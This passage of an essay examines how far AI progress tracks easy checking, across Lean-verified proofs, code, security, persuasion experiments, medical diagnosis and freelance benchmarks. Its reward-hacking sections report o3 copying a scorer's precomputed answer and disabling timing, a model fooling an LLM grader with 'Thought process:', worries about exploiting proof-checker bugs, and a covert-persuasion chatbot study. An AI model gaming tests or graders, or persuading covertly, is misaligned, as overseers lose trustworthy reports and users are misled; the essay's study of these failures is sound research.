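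None of this refutes the forecast, which predicts rapid spread once a system dominates a broad part of manual work the way engines dominate chess. No system clearly does so yet. The successes so far do suggest that the forecast's proponents underestimated the work needed to move from one physical task to the next. Ace and the racing drones succeeded with approximate physics because engineers could measure one ball or one type of drone very thoroughly and keep correcting the model. A robot that could learn a usable model of a new object after handling it for a few minutes would remove most of that work, and would be much better evidence for the forecast than another sporting victory.

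## Proofs, programs and algorithms, where a machine can check the answer

A computer can practise mathematics without physical measurements, unlike a table tennis robot, which needs engineers to measure the ball. The rules of logic are exact, and a program called a proof assistant can use them to check every step of a proof. Software has a weaker form of this advantage, because a computer can run a program and record what it does. If easy checking is enough for AI to dominate a task, AI should dominate these two fields first.

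### A proof as a game

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A complete Lean proof can be very short:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements *p* and *q*, if *p* ∧ *q* is true (∧ means "and"), then *q* ∧ *p* is also true. The label *h* stands for the assumption that *p* ∧ *q* is true. The other three lines are the proof.

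| Move | What it does | Goals still open |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | *q* ∧ *p* |
| `constructor` | Splits an "and" into its two halves | *q*, *p* |
| `exact h.right` | Proves *q* from the right half of *h* | *p* |
| `exact h.left` | Proves *p* from the left half of *h* | None |

The state of this game is the list of open goals, together with the assumptions. A move is a proof step, and Lean updates the list after each one. If the second move had been `exact h.left`, Lean would have rejected it, because the left half of *h* proves *p* and the open goal was *q*. The player wins when no goals remain. Lean's kernel, a small program that has to approve every proof, then makes the final check.

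Lean therefore simulates proof steps exactly and scores the result reliably. There is also no opponent and no hidden information. But each step in a proof has infinitely many options, compared with a few dozen legal moves in chess. A step can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, or introduce an intermediate claim that nobody has thought of before.

The score is also all or nothing. The number of open goals doesn't reliably measure progress, since the first move above was correct and raised it from one to two. Proofs, like the random password, therefore lack the last of Jason Wei's five properties, a score that ranks partial answers. They are still much easier to find than a password, because Lean checks each step separately and centuries of human proofs show which kinds of step tend to work.

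### How AlphaProof practised

DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, treated proving as a game and played it with a version of AlphaZero's method. Its network took the open goals as input, suggested steps, and estimated how much of the proof was left. A search tried the promising steps, and Lean returned the new goals. AlphaProof lost a point for each step, which favoured short proofs. When a step split a goal into several parts, AlphaProof scored the position by its hardest part, because every part has to be proved.

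AlphaZero could play millions of different games from one starting position, but a system gets little further practice from a theorem it has already proved. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each, which produced about 80 million statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but they were still useful practice because AlphaProof tried to disprove each statement as well as prove it.

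At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in total. On the hard problems, it trained on variations of each problem until it found a full proof.

A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the same contest. They worked within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean.

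### What AI proved in 2026

Research problems are harder to check than contest problems because nobody has a reference solution. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In May, a model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. OpenAI (2026) published the result with comments from experts. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot and was the first AI proof good enough for a top journal.

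Translating such proofs into Lean used to be slow. The Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, Hales's own subject, took about 20 years of human work to formalise. Hales recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic announced its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check their own papers.

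This made it practical to check new results almost immediately. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They translated the proof into Lean the next day, and the company released both versions on October 26, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

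In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns linear programming. A typical linear programming problem is to find the most profitable mix of products, given limits on labour and materials. The mixes within those limits form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one, so it can't be fast if even the shortest route is long.

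Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a polyhedron with *n* sides in *d* dimensions are at most *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that exceeds the limit by 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether the distance is always at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*.

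OpenAI's proof refutes the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polyhedra whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010. Huiberts had not looked at the proof when writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate.

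On the same day, OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programming that answers the field's other big question. Earlier efficient methods could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits, but the new one doesn't.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes up to any number *x* from 2,657 up is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π), which is about 550 for a million.

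On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's general model. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he released 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

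- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those checkers got through the whole proof in 28 minutes. Finding the proof took about six weeks, according to Alpöge's timeline, after more than 150 years of nobody managing it. This is a clear example of a task where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

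The proof also shrank quickly. On November 25, an Anthropic team released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed all the same kinds of checks.

### Whether the discovery needed the checker

In several of these cases, Lean was not part of the search, which suggests that the AI did not find the proof by guessing and checking, the way AlphaEvolve finds packings of hexagons. A chatbot produced the unit distance proof, and experts read it. The local smoothing proof existed a day before its Lean version. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had Claude try the Riemann hypothesis, and the attempt yielded a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude wrote that result up as a paper, and two mathematicians examined it while Claude and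 a third colleague produced a Lean version.

Other systems use the checker as they work. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that has a language model suggest proof strategies and then verifies each step in Lean. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems. The Riemann proof is hard to classify because Alpöge describes reaching the main ideas in conversation with Claude, but it is unclear how much Lean's checks helped Claude fill in the details. Lean certainly made it possible for the proof to be accepted, since nobody was going to referee 250,000 pages.

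So a model doesn't always need a checker when it makes a discovery, though it may have needed one earlier, while learning to reason. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers train reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and code because programs can grade those answers. A model could learn from millions of graded exercises and then write a long proof that no program grades. That would fit all of these cases, but developers publish too little about their training to confirm it.

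The checking view also produced better forecasts than the alternatives. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that a week before the proof appeared, they expected one around 2035. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Jason Wei's forecast of a few years was much closer, although strictly it doesn't cover proofs, which lack one of his five properties. But proof checkers have existed for decades, so a computer's ability to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was no evidence that one would appear in 2026 in particular.

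### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the formal version required *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 and less than 1, it would be true only because no such whole numbers exist, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

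An expert can spot an error like that in a single line. But a statement about advanced mathematics depends on definitions that may not be in Mathlib yet. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

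OpenAI's October release also shows that people can read too much into a Lean file. It included 290 papers with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Lean still seems worth using. OpenAI retracted three papers from the release because of a sign error, and none of them had been checked in Lean.

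The checker can also be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by a Lean developer, describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, which led some people to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, and it was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis.

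A Lean proof can also be sound when the written proof beside it is not. In September, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate all but guaranteed the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in a paper, summarised by Torres, that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If they are right, the theorem stands, but the written proof may be one that nobody has checked.

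A certificate also doesn't explain the proof. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof of a problem he left open in 2016 is correct, partly because of Lean, but expects to need some time to digest it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians who want ideas they can use elsewhere still have a large part of the work to do.

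### Tests and proofs for programs

Programming contests, like contest mathematics, suit AI because a machine can check the answers. The judges run each program on hidden test cases and accept it only if it passes them all within a time limit. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the top contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

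Tests are a weaker check than Lean because they cover only some inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A formal proof about the program can cover every input.

Such proofs used to take far too much work to be practical for ordinary software. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One of these properties, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

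That guarantee is strong but narrow. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a library can be free of memory errors and still compute the wrong answer. Somebody has to decide which properties to prove. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The company also needed to specify that the output contains the same customers as the input. A complete specification is easy to write for sorting but very hard to write for something like a payroll system.

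### Finding flaws and fixing them

A search for security flaws avoids this problem, because one successful attack is enough to show that something is wrong.

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious problem. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

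Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, which suggests that the attack was easy to confirm. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so withdrawing it caused very little disruption.

Fixing software that people already use is much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a fix.

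Some of this gap is delay, since maintainers need time to respond to thousands of reports. But fixing a flaw is also a different task from finding one, because a maintainer has to decide whether a repair will break other people's programs, release it, and persuade users to install it. This is an example of the sceptics' point about jobs, because AI became very good at the part with a clear score, and the unscored part now delays the rest.

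The unfixed flaws may do less harm than one would expect from their number. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, a share that has stayed roughly constant as the total has grown (Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). But maintainers can't know in advance which ones attackers will exploit.

### Who sets the problems

A system that practises programming needs a supply of problems as well as a way to check its answers. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, tried to get the problems from self-play. (This is Yuxiang Wei, not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.)

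One language model plays two roles. As the setter, it takes a real, working program, breaks it, and removes the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it receives the broken program and the missing tests, and has to make all the tests pass again. To close two loopholes, the researchers deleted the program's version history, where the solver could have looked up the original code, and restored the test files before scoring, so that editing the tests wouldn't help.

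The setter's reward depends on the share *s* of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks that it is real
- −0.8 if the solver always succeeds or always fails
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

The setter gets a reward of 0.82 for a bug that the solver fixes 10% of the time, 0.10 for one it fixes half the time, and −0.62 for one it fixes 90% of the time. The setter therefore does best with bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

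The setter's reward is only a proxy for how much a problem teaches the solver. Suppose the setter deletes a line that chose one of ten equally sensible default values, and the tests the solver can read don't reveal which one. The solver has to guess and succeeds about 10% of the time. The setter earns 0.82 for each such problem, but the solver learns nothing that would help with any other program. This happens less easily in Go, where a player can win only by exploiting an opponent's mistake.

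In practice, when the researchers simply asked the setter for bugs, it settled into trivial one-line changes from which the solver learned little. They got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes, and by turning the solver's failed repairs into new problems.

With those changes, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, and 7.8 points on a harder test. Throughout training, it outscored a model trained on bug reports and tests from people. Self-play can therefore work for software, but in addition to an exact environment and automatic tests, it needed people to work out what a useful problem looks like.

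People chose the problems in mathematics too. Erdős, Riemann and Hirsch posed their questions long before any AI could answer them, and the questions became famous because other mathematicians thought the answers would matter, which is a judgement Lean cannot score.

The Hirsch result shows that a correct answer can have little practical use. Huiberts reports, citing an AI model, that the smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. She adds that real simplex programs don't move strictly from corner to corner. Among other tricks, they slightly perturb the limits of the problem, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a version with such perturbations is fast. She concludes that the disproof has little practical relevance, except that it now proves that the perturbations help.

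## Tasks whose score is slow, partial or set by people

Most paid work has no checker like Lean. A tax adviser may learn that a scheme was illegal only three years later, or never. Proponents of the two-condition view expect AI to take longest to dominate work that involves people. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, expects slower progress on creative and strategic tasks, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

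Even a task with a definite answer can be hard to score. Toner's example is predicting whether a series of chemical reactions will produce a given substance, which takes a laboratory to check. Developers facing such a task tend to look for a number that is easier to obtain, and the system then learns to raise that number.

### How a higher score can mean worse work

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a customer-service chatbot on customer ratings. At the start, 80% of its replies are apologies that solve nothing and are rated 2 out of 5 on average. Another 19.9% are correct instructions, which get a 4 and solve the problem 80% of the time. The remaining 0.1% promise a refund that the company will never pay. These get a 5, because customers rate the chat before they find out that the refund isn't coming.

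Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from where it started, as DeepSeek did. With the usual form of that penalty, the best policy for the training score gives each kind of reply a share proportional to

old share × e^(*k* × rating)

where *k* grows as the penalty weakens. The shares then have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

| *k* | Apologies | Correct instructions | False promises | Average rating | Problems solved |
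|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 2.4 | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 90% | 3% | 3.9 | 72% |
| 5 | 0% | 57% | 43% | 4.4 | 46% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 5.0 | 1% |

The rating is a good proxy at first. Most of the early gain comes from replacing useless apologies with correct instructions, so customers are happier and more of them get help. After that, the rating keeps rising while the chatbot gets worse, and a developer who watches only the rating has no reason to stop. Reading 100 conversations before training probably wouldn't have helped, since there is a 90% chance that none would contain a false promise.

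Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large grading model in place of human judgement and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers according to a small grader, the true score changed by about

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from ordinary answers, and *α* and *β* depend on the grader. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

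Tests that programmers write can fail in the same way. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which was to make a calculation run faster, o3 instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and disabled part of the timing. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of runs. METR thought the difference might be because the model could see all the scoring code in the research tasks.

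METR also asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. So o3 hadn't simply misunderstood the task. This is mildly encouraging for using models as graders, because a model may recognise cheating that a test can't detect.

### Graders that are themselves models

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to grade answers. Toner points out that such a model can grade almost anything, including work it couldn't do itself, just as a bad designer can recognise a good logo. But its grades may not match what people care about, so developers have to check them separately for each kind of problem.

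A rubric makes the grader's job easier. Someone lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight *w*. The grader only decides whether the answer meets each item (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0), and the score is

Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Say the question is about chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and 2 for avoiding jargon. A reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance and avoids jargon, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7.

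Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models this way in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Most questions in medical conversations have no answer key. On HealthBench, a test of such conversations, their best version scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained on a grader's overall impression of each answer.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped answering questions and wrote only a short opening such as "Thought process:", which the grader accepted as correct. Many other graders, including commercial ones, could make the same mistake, sometimes in response to a single colon. Adding empty answers of this kind, labelled "wrong", to a grader's training data nearly eliminated the problem.

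This resembles the patches to KataGo, which stopped the known attack but not the next one. Learned graders extend the checking view to work that no program could grade before, but the system in training can learn to fool them.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Persuasion is a useful test of the claim that tasks involving people will be the last that AI dominates. Researchers can measure its outcome by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, but nobody has a faithful simulator of the person being persuaded.

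*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading general models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten British policy proposals. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the shift in opinion relative to that of people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

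| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research, choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |

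The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Ace similarly owes some of its table tennis wins to its cameras and motors. A campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, so the lead is real wherever people argue by text. It might be much smaller in speech, because listeners can't take in words much faster than people can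 say them.

In a further experiment, an AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising donations. Participants talked to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found in surveys of 19,145 people that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

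These results count against the forecast that tasks with people come last, but they don't fit the checking view neatly either. The experiments used general models instructed to give facts and didn't train them on simulated people. Skills from other training most likely carried over, which Karpathy treats as the weaker route to automation.

### What the persuasion score leaves out

A shift in opinion is still a proxy for most of what a persuader might want, partly because it fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they no longer detected an effect from the human persuaders. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

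The score also doesn't measure whether claims are true. The average number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Training a model on opinion change would therefore teach it to make more claims, with little pressure for them to be true, much like the chatbot with its refunds.

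A chatbot can also persuade only the people who talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform with web search and a phone app and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

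The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would be swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point swing is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up, although the researchers had chosen it because it relates to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

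That explains only some of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of users who saw at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. This is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

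The chatbot could have pushed harder, but even at this level users were slightly more likely than the control group to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions.

Sceptics can fairly cite this result in support of their view. An AI that beats every expert at a 14-minute conversation has mastered one task in a campaigner's job, but a campaigner also has to get people to have that conversation.

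### Language models as stand-ins for people

A developer who wanted a system to practise persuasion as AlphaZero practised chess would need millions of simulated people. Language models are the obvious candidates, and they are good at predicting how people respond on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, though it tended to overestimate their size.

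Individual people's answers are harder to predict. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant from a large amount of information about that person, then gave the twins and the people the same 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

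So a simulated public might already be good enough to choose between two leaflets, but it predicts poorly what will change a particular person's mind. Practising on simulated voters would probably make this worse, because a system could learn arguments that work mainly on language models, much as the search in Ataraxos exploited quirks of its own network. The two-condition view is right that people are hard to simulate, but wrong, at least for persuasion, that a system would need to simulate them.

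### Diagnosis as a scored game

Doctors often don't find out whether they were right, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. This makes medicine partly what Hogarth calls a wicked environment. Microsoft avoided this problem by using cases whose diagnoses were already known. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned each of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a game-like exercise.

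The player starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask a question, order a test, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a five-point rubric that physicians wrote. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or 5, which means it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one. The game also adds up the cost of the tests.

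The published cases don't include every test a player might order. At first, the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available" for missing tests, which revealed that the player was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it generate fictional results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers found eight possible problems and no leaked diagnoses.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A model working without the panel suspected the antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser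 first and diagnosed the patient correctly for $795.

*Science* published the full study in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%.

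The margin is very large, but the comparison was with individual generalists. A hospital would normally send cases this hard to specialists, but none took part. In the 2025 version of the study, the physicians also spent an average of only 12 minutes on each case.

The New England Journal cases contain no healthy patients, so the score doesn't penalize suspecting a rare disease in a healthy person, which in a clinic would cause needless worry and testing. The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, get frightened and describe symptoms vaguely. The score uses money as a proxy for pain, risk and waiting. Nobody knows yet whether the system's diagnoses would lead to better health, though EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

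In another study, models' scores depended heavily on which part of diagnosis was tested. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did badly at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms, which a doctor needs to do when first seeing a patient.

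The verdicts of Microsoft's Judge matched those of physicians on 107 of 112 diagnoses, which is excellent for a learned grader, and the physicians thought four of the other five verdicts were too strict. But MAI-DxO only organises the work of an existing model, and wasn't trained against the Judge or on the game at all. The Judge has therefore not been tested under the kind of optimisation pressure that made the graders in Zhao and colleagues' experiments fail.

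This also limits how much the result supports the two-condition view, because the simulator was used for testing and not for training. The result supports the checking view slightly more, since known answers made the progress visible. Sceptics reply that diagnosis is only part of patient care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai, making much the same point about another diagnostic system. He called that system "possibly ready for prime time" and said the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

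### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closest to testing AI on whole pieces of paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

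The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and some of its failures were as basic as corrupt or missing files. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Agents' success rate on whole projects can rise suddenly while their success rate on the parts rises steadily. If a project has ten parts and a client rejects it when any of them fails, a success rate of 2.5% means getting each part right about 69% of the time, and 41.3% means about 92%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example supports the sceptics' prediction that agents do much worse on whole projects than on the tasks inside them. It also suggests that the gap can close quickly.

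I count the index as evidence against the view that work without an automatic score would remain hard for AI for many years. The result fits Toner's 2025 guess that developers would automate grading for only a small share of useful tasks, and that skills from those tasks would carry over well enough for small, hand-picked sets of examples to be enough to train AI on the rest.

The best system still fails on most of the projects in the index, so AI systems do not dominate this work. The index also leaves out work that requires dealing with the client during the job, such as tutoring, and for many freelancers dealing with the client is the hard part.

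### Research

METR found the same direction of progress in tasks related to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation, and that they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This fits poorly with the strict version of the checking view, in which progress should be concentrated where checking is easy. However, METR's most precise figure, that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, comes from tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has an equally good measure for other tasks, so it is hard to say how far behind models are on them.

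In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models the harder task of inventing an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

This task has a clean score, because an experiment can measure whether a training method improves a model and by how much. But the models lacked a good enough idea to start from, and each attempt was expensive, which limited how many they could make. The result therefore supports the sceptics on the question of new ideas. It doesn't count against more careful versions of the checking view, such as Karpathy's, which requires that a system can make many attempts.

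Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

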